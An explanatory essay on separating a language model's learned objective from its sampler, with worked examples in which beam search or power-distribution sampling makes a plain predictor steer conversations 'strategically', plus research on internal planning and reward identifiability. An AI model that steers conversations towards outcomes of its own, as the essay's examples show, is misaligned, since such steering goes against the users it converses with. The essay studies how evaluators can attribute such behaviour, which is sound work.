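# Whether a model's behaviour comes from its learned objective or from how it is sampled

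## What training fixes and what the sampler adds

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. For a given prompt, what it writes depends on its weights and its sampler. Training produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible next piece is. The sampler, which many papers call a decoder, uses those probabilities to choose the next piece. Engineers can replace the sampler without changing the weights, and doing so can change the text a great deal.

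AI safety researchers want to know what goals, if any, training has given a system, and they mostly have to judge this from its behaviour. But if a model acts cautiously, or seems to plan several moves ahead, that behaviour may come partly from the sampler, not just from training. The online post *Sampling Effects on Strategic Behavior* explores how changing the sampling method can switch a model between non-strategic and strategic behaviour.

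### Tokens, weights and the next-token distribution

The small pieces of text, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. A model works from a fixed list of them, typically tens of thousands long. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of weights at between a billion and a trillion, with 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3. The network uses these weights to compute a score for every token on the list, given the text so far. A standard formula, the softmax, exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. This gives probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text.

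Basic training adjusts a model's weights to make the text in a huge corpus as probable as possible. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights further to favour outputs that earn a high reward. Either way, training produces a set of weights that gives, for every context, a probability distribution over possible next words. Aboulalaâ warns against the phrase "predict the next best word" because the model doesn't supply a best word, and picking one is a separate decision with its own criterion.

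The same distinction arises in copyright law, where courts have begun to ask whether a model contains a copy of a book or can merely produce one. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, illustrate it with the word "Harry", which a model may continue with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. The weights are the same in both runs. How often each name appears depends on the model's distribution and the rule for sampling from it.

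### The samplers

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines decoding as whatever turns a model's output distributions into a sequence of text, and distinguishes it from training and prompt-writing. Most of what follows involves only a few decoding methods.

Plain sampling draws each token at random with the probability the weights give it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token covers a stretch as long as its probability and the dart is equally likely to land anywhere. Plain sampling is the only rule whose output follows the model's own distribution exactly, so it is the natural baseline for studying the weights. In practice, though, it sometimes picks implausible tokens. Thousands of these have a tiny probability each but perhaps 3 per cent together, so a 500-token output will almost certainly include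 at least one, which then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

Temperature, written T, resizes the stretches before the throw. The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Take two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.99 and 0.01. At T = 2 the exponent is one half. The square roots are about 0.95 and 0.32, and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25. At T = 1 nothing changes. The order of the tokens never changes either, only the odds: 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1, or 3 to 1. Suppose the likelier token opens a refusal and the other opens an answer to a risky request. The same weights then yield 99 refusals in a hundred, or 75, and a tester would probably describe two different characters. (Raising the probability of whole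 texts to a power, instead of working token by token, gives something else, the power distribution.)

Truncation removes the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from them. No single k suits every context. With k = 50, the sampler keeps 49 poor candidates after "The capital of France is", but it may throw away good ones after "The story begins with". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies with the context. Engineers often combine truncation with temperature. Both kinds of truncation can eliminate a rare behaviour. If the only token that starts the behaviour is cut, the behaviour's rate drops from, say, one in two hundred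 to zero, even though the weights still give that token the same probability.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an easy case using the same French sentence, where taking the top token is fine because "Paris" has probability 0.92. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same text. But it picks each token without considering what could follow, so it may miss a good text that begins with a slightly less probable word.

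Beam search is a partial remedy. It keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, retains the best few by total probability, and returns the most probable text it has found. Suppose word A has probability 0.6 as an opening and word B has 0.4, but the best follow-up to A has probability 0.5 and the best follow-up to B has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a two-word text of probability 0.30. Beam search with two beams keeps both openings and returns the text starting with B, which has probability 0.36. Each added token multiplies the total by a number below one, so raw probability favours short texts. Implementations usually correct for length, which is another design choice independent of the model's weights.

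The same weights can produce very different text depending on the sampler. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in an Andean valley. Beam search with 32 beams soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Plain sampling produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor talking nonsense to Sky News. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, which is why a method that seeks high-probability text gets caught in a loop. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and new models shouldn't be expected to fail this crudely. Still, an observer who saw only one of the outputs might well call the system fixated if it came from beam search, or scatterbrained if it came from plain sampling.

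Best-of-N draws N complete answers and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer may be another model or a set of automatic tests. This selection can make behaviour that the trained model rarely produces much more common. If 5 per cent of answers contain some trick, and the scorer always ranks an answer with the trick above one without it, then best-of-16 returns an answer with the trick about 56 per cent of the time (one minus 0.95 to the sixteenth power).

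A sampler can have an aim of its own, as best-of-N clearly does. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same is true of simpler sampling rules. In its account, a sampler picks, at each step, the distribution over tokens that maximises the expected model score minus a penalty. With no penalty, the solution is greedy decoding. With a penalty on low entropy, meaning on distributions that are too concentrated, the solution is temperature sampling, and the temperature is the weight on the penalty. This is a mathematical description and does not imply that a temperature setting has goals, but it places part of what looks like optimisation outside the weights. The paper also introduces a token-level sampler designed to cover good alternatives across several draws. Without any training, it raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight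 Qwen model on a mathematics benchmark from 53.0 to 71.6 per cent. This is one of the paper's more favourable results, because it was measured at temperature 0.9, where ordinary sampling did worst.

Commercial products add more layers. Lemley and Cooper mention prompt processing and output filters. Others include standing instructions, feedback loops, and the reasoning budget, which is the amount of text a model may write for itself before answering. These layers and the sampler make up the run-time procedure, and any precise claim about a model's behaviour should include the settings of this procedure. *BEAVER* (2025), a verification method, computes bounds on the probabilities of a model's outputs after temperature and truncation are applied. It requires the sampler to stay the same, since a bound that holds at T = 1 may not hold at T = 2.

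### Three senses of "objective"

A woman teaches her dog to fetch by giving it a treat whenever the ball lands at her feet. The training objective is the quantity that the training process is meant to increase, which here is the number of balls that land at her feet. The learned objective is what the dog has come to want, which could be the treat or her attention, with the ball as a means to it. The apparent objective is the goal an observer infers from behaviour, as when a neighbour watches the dog and decides that it loves the game for its own sake.

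*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls these three senses the base objective, the mesa-objective and the behavioral objective. Its machine learning example is a program that earns reward for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same scores in training. Only a maze with blue doors, and red objects that are not doors, would show which the program had learned.

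A model may have no learned objective at all. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and an observer could call that its goal, but nothing inside the cap searches for ways to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues treat the presence of a goal as a fact about a system's internal structure, which input and output alone do not settle. The objective in a language model's basic training is to assign high probability to the corpus. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in this objective refers to the world or to whether a statement is true. Whether the weights encode anything further, and what, is an open question for each model.

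The 2019 account by Hubinger and colleagues needs one adjustment for language models. In that account, the trained program acts directly on its input, so its learned objective, if it has one, determines its apparent objective. In a language model, the sampler comes between the weights and the action. The apparent objective therefore depends on both the weights and the sampler, and it can change while the learned objective stays the same.

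### Two counterfactual tests

To attribute a behaviour to a cause is to say what would have happened without it. Researchers can test this by changing either the weights or the sampler, keeping the other fixed, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For instance, they can change the weights by going back to the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

Sometimes the tests all indicate that a behaviour comes from the weights. Lemley and Cooper prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" under greedy decoding, and it continued with the text of the first Harry Potter book word for word. At each step, one token had a very high probability. For passages like this one, a reasonable sampler has only a few continuations to choose from, sometimes just one, so changing the sampler would make little difference.

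Anthropic's text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text from its Claude models, is close to the opposite case. In Anthropic's example, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All*, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number settles the choice. According to Raschka's *Claude Text Watermarking*, a secret key and the preceding tokens influence that randomness, and over many tokens the choices form a detectable pattern. The watermark is used across models with different weights, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists it for models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. But changing the sampler can remove it. Anthropic warns that text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if the user alters temperature, top-p or top-k.

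Most worrying behaviour lies between these two, where the causes can interact. In an example with invented numbers, a model makes a single decision between two options, one of them risky. The old weights give the risky option a probability of 0.4, and the new weights give it 0.6. The rates in the table follow from these probabilities.

| Rate of the risky option | Plain sampling | Greedy decoding |
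|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40% | 0% |
| New weights | 60% | 100% |

The new weights add 20 percentage points under plain sampling and 100 under greedy decoding. Switching to greedy decoding removes 40 points with the old weights and adds 40 with the new ones, so the direction of the sampler's effect depends on the training.

Now suppose a company makes both changes and the rate goes from 40 to 100 per cent. The amount of this 60-point rise attributed to training depends on the order of the changes. If the weights change first, training adds 20 points, but if the sampler changes first, training adds 100. Averaging over the two orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value, assigns all 60 points to the weights and none to the sampler. That result could mislead an engineer, who can still move the rate by 40 points by changing the sampler alone. No fixed percentage of the behaviour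 belongs to either cause. The tests measure the effect of one change while the other factor stays at a stated value, which is usually what someone needs to make a decision.

Who can run these tests depends on their access to the model. Anyone with a model's weights on their own machine can vary the sampler freely, although Lemley and Cooper caution that changing the numerical precision or hardware can subtly shift the distribution itself. Closed models can restrict sampler settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that requests to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. A table that a user posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, indicates that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings either. Changing the weights requires a second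 version of the same model with different training, which for closed models is mostly available only to people who work at the company.

The evidence on how training and sampling combine is therefore of four kinds. Constructed examples and proofs show, under stated assumptions, what can happen and what no amount of observation could reveal. Conceptual arguments address what it would mean for a goal to belong to the weights. Controlled experiments apply one of the two tests, or occasionally both, to real models. Incidents in deployed systems provide examples of real behaviour, but several things may have changed at once.

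## How a search rule can make a plain predictor act strategically

Beam search can choose a text with an unlikely first word if the words after it are likely enough. In a conversation, this can look like strategy. The online post on sampling and strategic behaviour shows this with an invented conversation small enough to work out by hand.

### The K conversation

Every turn in the conversation is one of eleven statements, A to K. Someone opens with a statement from A to J. At turn 1, the reply repeats the opening statement with probability 0.9 and is K with probability 0.1. After a K, every later turn is also K. After a repeat, each later turn is a fresh random pick from A to J, with probability 0.1 for each.

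A model learns to predict the next turn from a large collection of these conversations. Assume it learns all the probabilities exactly. Its training rewards only accurate prediction, so it has no incentive to steer a conversation.

K is the wrong guess for turn 1 nine times in ten, but it makes the rest of the conversation perfectly predictable. After a repeat, each later guess is right only one time in ten. Opening with K is "strategic" only in the sense that it trades accuracy on the first turn for later turns that are easier to predict.

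How often the system opens with K depends on the sampler. Greedy decoding never opens with K, because K has probability 0.1 and the repeat has 0.9. Plain sampling opens with K 10 per cent of the time, as the speakers in the training data do. The odds are 9 to 1, as in the earlier temperature example, so K's share falls to 1.2 per cent at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25 per cent at temperature 2. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 never picks K, because the repeat's probability of 0.9 already exceeds the threshold.

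Beam search with two beams keeps both openings after turn 1, the repeat at probability 0.9 and K at 0.1. At turn 2 the repeat splits into ten continuations with probability 0.09 each. K has only one continuation, so it stays at 0.1 and now ranks first. By turn 4 the best ordinary conversation has a probability of 0.0009, and the all-K conversation is still at 0.1. With the same weights, beam search therefore returns the repeat every time if it stops after turn 1, and opens with K every time if it searches two or more turns.

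In a real chat, the user writes every other turn. Beam search fills in those turns too and picks whichever user replies raise the total probability. So the K opening leads to the high total probability that the search found only if real users answer K with K, as the people in the training data did.

### Sharpening whole texts

Beam search is deterministic, but a random sampler can have the same lean. The power distribution takes the probability p(x) of each whole text x, raises it to a power α above 1, and divides by the sum of the results over all texts:

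p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed this distribution as a target for sampling from models that have had no reinforcement learning. It resembles sampling at a low temperature, with T = 1/α, but Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent. The K conversation shows how much they can differ.

Suppose α = 2 and the conversation has two turns. The all-K conversation has probability 0.1, which squares to 0.01. Each of the ten ordinary conversations has probability 0.09, which squares to 0.0081, for a total of 0.081. K's share is therefore 0.01/0.091, or 11 per cent. With three turns, there are a hundred ordinary conversations, each with probability 0.009. Their squares add up to 0.0081, so K's share rises to 55 per cent. With four turns, it is 92.5 per cent. Temperature 0.5 applies the same exponent to each turn separately,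 and K's share stays at 1.2 per cent however long the conversation gets.

The two methods add and square in a different order. Low temperature weighs an opening by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it, then squaring the total. For the repeat in the two-turn case, that gives 0.9 squared, or 0.81. The power distribution squares each text's probability before adding, which gives 0.081. Splitting an opening's probability among many continuations therefore greatly reduces its weight under the power distribution but doesn't change it under low temperature. K's probability isn't split, so its weight is 0.01 under both.

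The power distribution can't be computed directly for a real model, because that would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with a trial-and-error procedure called Metropolis–Hastings. The program generates a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything from there, and compares probabilities to determine whether to keep the new version.

Suppose the draft is an ordinary four-turn conversation and the program rewrites it from turn 1 by plain sampling. With α = 2, the chance of accepting the new version is its probability divided by the old one's, up to a maximum of 1. One rewrite in ten comes out as all K, which is 111 times as probable as the draft, so the program accepts it. From an all-K draft, nine rewrites in ten are ordinary, but the program accepts each with a chance of only 0.009. Each rewrite therefore has a 0.1 chance of turning an ordinary draft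 into all K, and a 0.0081 chance of turning an all-K draft back into an ordinary one. In the long run the draft is all K for 0.1/0.1081 of the time, which is 92.5 per cent again. The program does this without planning, by rewriting at random and tending to keep versions that are probable under the model.

### Why a predictable future wins

A general result lies behind these figures. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, compare the odds of any two candidate tokens, a and b, under the power distribution and under the matching temperature. Their Proposition 1 gives the ratio between the two sets of odds:

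(power odds of a over b) / (temperature odds of a over b) = exp[(1 − α)(H_α(a) − H_α(b))]

H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of the model's distribution over continuations of a, and it measures how widely the model spreads its probability among them. For α = 2, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that two independently drawn continuations are identical. If only one continuation is possible, the two draws always match and the entropy is zero. As the probability spreads over more continuations, matches become rarer and the entropy rises.

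Because 1 − α is negative, whole-text sharpening favours the token whose continuation has lower entropy. If two tokens are equally probable now, the one with the more predictable continuation gains.

The entropy after K is zero. After a repeat, an n-turn conversation has 10^(n−1) equally likely continuations, so two draws match with probability 1/10^(n−1) and the entropy is (n − 1) log 10. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore 10^(n−1), which is 10, 100 and 1,000 for conversations of two, three and four turns. At temperature 0.5 the odds of K over a repeat are 0.01 to 0.81, or 1 to 81. Multiplying them by these factors gives odds of 10, 100 and 1,000 to 81, which correspond to the probabilities of 11, 55 and 92.5 per cent found by direct counting.

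Larger exponents widen the gap. At α = 4, Karan and Du's default, the model opens a three-turn conversation with K 99.3 per cent of the time. At the matching temperature of 0.25, it does so about once in 6,600 conversations. Only one of these settings makes the model more conservative, although an engineer might expect both to.

Tomihari and Sato also show that a sampler can't get this effect with little computation. Their Proposition 2 covers samplers that build a text one token at a time and use weights to correct for the errors. Those weights vary least when the sampler draws each token from the power distribution's own next-token probabilities, and computing these requires a sum over all possible endings. A rule that uses only the model's next-token probabilities has just 0.9 and 0.1 to work with, and these don't reflect what makes K attractive.

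### What each rule maximises

| Sampler | What it implicitly maximises | Opens with K (2, 3, 4 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Probability of the next turn | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | As plain sampling, within the most probable turns | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | Expected log-probability of the next turn, plus half its entropy | 1.2%, 1.2%, 1.2% |
| Plain sampling | Expected log-probability plus entropy, which reproduces the model's distribution | 10%, 10%, 10% |
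| Temperature 2 | Expected log-probability of the next turn, plus twice its entropy | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | Expected log-probability of the whole text, plus half its entropy | 11%, 55%, 92.5% |
| Beam search, two beams | Probability of the whole text, approximately | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The middle column shows entropy in the ordinary sense, a measure of variety. Temperature 0.5 and the power distribution differ only in the unit they apply to, which is a single turn for the first and a whole text for the second. Over four turns, this difference raises K from 1.2 to 92.5 per cent.

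Maximising the probability of a whole text is an odd goal because, as Aboulalaâ points out, the most probable text is the best answer under a score that gives one point for matching the true text exactly and nothing otherwise. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead gives credit for partial similarity. It draws sample texts from the model and returns the candidate that is most similar to them on average.

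Suppose the score is the number of matching turns. In a four-turn conversation, an all-K guess matches 0.4 turns on average, because one sample in ten is all K. A repeat followed by ordinary statements matches 1.17. The all-K guess scores higher only in conversations of more than 81 turns. So looking ahead produces the K opening only if the score also favours it.

That calculation assumes the guess has no effect on the conversation. If the system's own words instead enter the conversation and change what follows, an opening K is still wrong nine times in ten as a forecast of turn 1, but it makes the next three turns certain. The expected number of correct predictions is then 3.1 out of four, compared with 1.2 for a repeat. We can't tell from the training data which calculation applies, because finished conversations look the same whether or not anyone will act on the predictions.

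### Search errors and model errors

Machine translation researchers faced a version of this problem years before chatbots. When a system that used beam search produced a bad translation, they wanted to know whether the search or the model was at fault. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes two failures. In a search error, the decoder fails to find the translation that the model scores highest. In a model error, the model scores a worse translation above a better one. Search errors seemed the more likely cause because beam search examines so few candidates.

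*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested this with a search that provably finds the most probable translation. Each extra token can only lower a text's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete one so far. They ran it on 2,169 sentences from a standard English–German test. BLEU, in the table, measures overlap with a human translation.

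| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation. This was nearly always the case for source sentences longer than about 40 tokens. With a stronger model, the top-scoring translation was empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences. The system had worked only because beam search usually failed to find the top-scoring translation. Even with a beam size of 100, the search missed it for 53.6 per cent of sentences, and quality fell as translations became too short.

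An empty translation has the same structure as K. Its first token, the end-of-text marker, is improbable, but after that nothing remains to predict. Suppose the marker has a probability of one in a thousand at the start, and a good 20-token translation has an average probability of 0.6 per token. The good translation then has a total probability of about 0.00004, which makes the empty one 27 times as probable. These numbers are invented, but Stahlberg and Byrne likewise trace the failure to a bias towards short outputs. Forbidding very short translations didn't fix it, because the search then returned translations only slightly longer than the limit.

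A search for high probability favours text that is easy to predict. Depending on the material, the result may look cunning, lazy or repetitive. The same arithmetic produces both an empty translation and the K opening. Nobody would call an empty translation scheming, so observers should be slower to read intent into either.

The K conversation is also hard to classify as either a search error or a model error. Even if an engineer thinks K is a bad opening, beam search has made no search error, because K does begin the most probable conversation. By the survey's definition the fault is then a model error, but the model's probabilities match the data perfectly. The fault lies in the decision to search for the most probable whole text.

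### How far the example reaches

K already opened one in ten of the training conversations. These samplers can promote a very rare opening, but not one with a probability of zero. In a four-turn conversation, an exact search would still choose K if K opened only one training conversation in 500, and with six turns, one in 50,000 would be enough. Two-beam search is less able to promote rare openings in practice, because a real model has thousands of possible openings and the search keeps only the two most probable at the first step. The post on strategic behaviour suggests that testers could deliberately run a model under far-sighted samplers to bring out rare and troubling behaviour early.

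A less obvious weakness is that K's victory depends on how the data label the statements. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016) gives an example. Someone who is asked what day it is answers "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time and names each of the seven days 10 per cent of the time. A perfect model of this person at temperature 0.5 answers "I don't know" 56 per cent of the time, because the probability of a knowledgeable answer is split seven ways. If the data record all seven days as "I do know", the model answers "I don't know" only 15.5 per cent of the time at the same temperature.

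The same relabelling removes K's advantage, which is that it can be put in only one way. If the data recorded A to J as a single category, "ordinary remark", an ordinary conversation would have probability 0.9 at any length and beam search would never open with K. Real language has many cases like this. A stock refusal may have one standard wording while a helpful answer has thousands, so whole-text sharpening could make a model refuse more often without changing the probability its weights give to refusing.

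Nothing in the example requires the model to represent a plan. Its weights encode that K is rare at turn 1 and that K follows K. The comparison between the two futures takes place in the search program, which would do the same for any table of probabilities. (Whether the strategy then belongs to the model, the program or the pair is a separate question.)

Current chatbots also differ from the example in both sampler and training. Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 conversational systems had stopped using beam search and normally sampled at random with temperature and top-p, with p usually between 0.9 and 0.95. Neither value favours K in the K conversation, since p = 0.9 removes it and p = 0.95 leaves it at 10 per cent.

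Training matters more, because it can build the sampler's bias into the weights. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises expected reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the reference model. Tomihari and Sato prove that if the reward is the log-probability that the reference model gives to the whole text, the optimum is exactly the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. In the K conversation, setting β = 1 would produce weights that open four-turn conversations with K 92.5 per cent of the time under plain sampling. Ordinary supervised training on texts drawn from the power distribution has the same target. After either kind of training, the bias towards K would persist even if an engineer removed the search program.

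Developers seldom use log-probability as the reward, and a reward for helpfulness or correct answers may favour quite different openings. Still, the equivalence shows that training can move a behaviour from the sampler into the weights without visibly changing the model's output.

### Planning inside the weights

In the K example the model doesn't look ahead, but trained language models sometimes do. Looking ahead can help even with pure next-word prediction. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives the example of asking what to call someone who studies the stars. To predict that the answer begins with "An" rather than "A", a model has to anticipate the word "astronomer".

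Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write a lead-up that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to predict a later word from the model's internal state isn't enough, because the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable, even though the program doesn't plan.

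Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" should follow. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest model in the main experiments, with 14 billion weights, got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. They then located internal signals that represented the planned word. Switching these off made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures, even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

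*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts a model that improvises a line and looks for a rhyme at the end with one that chooses the rhyme first and writes towards it. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. Without intervention, it ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

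Open models show less of this. Hanna and Ameisen could push the larger Qwen-3 models towards a different rhyme in about 40 per cent of couplets, but the words before it did little to prepare for the new ending. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied the internal state at the line break from one couplet into another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the most effective layer, 63 per cent of the continuations switched to the transplanted rhyme, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78 per cent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none switched, although a simple classifier could detect the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Those models used the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme.

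*What's the plan?* (2026) finds planning to be more widespread, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Part of the disagreement is about where the models keep the rhyme information. The paper's test for forward planning looks for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and Ma and Rui take its results to mean that most of the models keep the information at the last word. Ma and Rui tested whether the information moves on to the line break, and found that it had a causal role there in only one of their models.

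For a much larger model, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates internal states into sentences. For the carrot couplet, the translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 represented "rabbit" in advance. Translations are sometimes wrong, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm findings by other means. On its own, this is weaker evidence than an experiment in which changing the internal state changes the line.

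Given these findings, an engineer can't conclude from the K example that a system has no foresight just because its sampler picks one token at a time, since the weights may supply the foresight. The experiments also add to the earlier tests, which change the weights or the sampler. Here researchers keep both fixed and alter one internal representation as the model runs. If the text leading up to the ending changes along with the ending, the look-ahead is in the model.

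A model can plan in this way without preferring K. A perfect predictor of the K conversations gives K a probability of 0.1 at turn 1, whether or not it represents the later turns internally, because that is K's frequency in the data. Looking ahead to "accountant" helps a model match what people write, but it doesn't make the model steer the text towards sentences that are easier to predict. That steering has to come from a whole-text sampler or from training that scores the model on the consequences of its own choices.

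Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning on a model's own output also matters for planning. During basic training, the model always sees the true preceding text, so failing to predict "an" doesn't change the text it continues from. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from whatever it wrote, which may put more pressure on it to plan. They did not test this hypothesis.

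## Why outputs alone cannot separate a stronger preference from a lower temperature

The K conversation is easy to analyse because we know both the model's probabilities and the sampler. Someone observing a real system often has only its outputs. Even with two options and unlimited observations, the observer can't tell from the outputs whether the system strongly prefers one option or has a weaker preference and chooses with little randomness.

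### Reward gaps and temperature

Suppose a program chooses between tea and coffee. Its odds of choosing tea are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee and T is the temperature. A gap of 1 at temperature 0.5 gives odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the program chooses tea 88 per cent of the time. A gap of 2 at temperature 1 and a gap of 10 at temperature 5 give the same percentage. Observing a million more choices would make the estimate of that percentage more precise, but it would not help distinguish between these explanations, because the odds depend only on the gap divided by the temperature.

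The softmax formula has the same form, with a token's score in place of the reward. Doubling all of a language model's scores has exactly the same effect on its text as halving the sampler's temperature.

Economists face this problem when they infer consumers' preferences from their choices. In the standard logit model, an option's value to a consumer has one part that depends on measurable features, such as price, and a random part that the economist can't observe. Under the usual assumption about the random part, the odds that a consumer picks one option over another are exp(gap/scale), where gap is the difference between the options' measurable parts and scale measures how widely the random part varies. Economists can estimate only the ratio from choices, so they fix the scale by convention, usually at 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*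 (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) connects the inference of rewards from behaviour to dynamic discrete choice, the branch of this work that deals with sequences of decisions.

The convention matters when an economist compares two groups. If the estimated weights on price and travel time are twice as large in one city as in another, commuters in the first city may care twice as much about both, or they may choose less erratically. Ratios within a group avoid the problem. If a saved minute has a weight of 0.1 and a saved dollar 0.4, a minute is worth 25 cents whatever the scale, because the scale divides both weights and cancels in the ratio. Similarly, a chatbot's choices might show that it weighs accuracy twice as heavily as brevity, but not how strong either preference is apart from the noise.

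### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Several theorems state what it could recover from unlimited data. Each assumes a particular link between rewards and actions, and most assume that the observer knows the temperature.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximises its expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. The result is a softmax chooser with temperature λ that takes future rewards into account. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, the rewards that explain its behaviour are exactly those of the form

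f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later relative to one now, v is the value of being in each situation, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the situations that may follow. The observer can choose v freely, and any choice gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. This is because n situations and k actions give nk rewards to find, but the k probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one value for each situation.

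Because v can be chosen freely, the observer can't tell immediate rewards from future ones. A student who goes to the library every day may enjoy libraries or may want a degree. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, by also watching the agent under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment.

Suppose an agent goes left or right, gets a reward for the move and another one step later, and then stops. It goes left 88 per cent of the time with a discount factor of 0.5 and 94 per cent of the time with a discount factor of 0.9, which are log-odds of 2 and 2.8. Let "now" and "later" be the extra reward from going left at each step. If the temperature is 1, then now + 0.5 × later = 2 and now + 0.9 × later = 2.8, so now is 1 and later is 2. If the temperature is 0.5, the same data give 0.5 and 1. We can infer from the two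 discount factors that the later difference in reward is twice the immediate one, but the overall size of the rewards remains as uncertain as before.

Skalse and colleagues describe which other differences between rewards have no effect on the choices of a softmax agent with a known temperature. One is a bonus that the agent gets for entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Another is a shift of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average the same, such as replacing a fixed payment with a lottery ticket worth the same on average. An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less about its reward, because its behaviour shows only which actions are best.

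Noise in a judge's choices can therefore help an observer measure how strong its preferences are. Suppose a judge prefers essay A to essay B 88 per cent of the time and B to C 62 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the gap between A and B is about four times the gap between B and C. A perfectly consistent judge would choose A over B and B over C every time, so an observer would learn only the order. A language model behaves the same way under greedy decoding. If there are two possible tokens, it always picks the more likely one, whether that token's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. Skalse and colleagues point out that the advantage of noise depends heavily on its exact form.

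Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the observer assumes the wrong temperature for a softmax chooser, this only multiplies the recovered reward by a positive number. The recovered reward therefore still ranks every possible policy in the right order. No other mistake about the agent is always this harmless. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor, or about how actions change the environment, the best policy under the recovered reward may not be the best under the true reward.

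A reward inferred from a model's behaviour in tests is also not guaranteed to hold in deployment, where the environment may differ. Skalse and Abate show that if the environment's dynamics change at all, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. This is a worst case, and an observer with sensible prior beliefs about rewards may do better.

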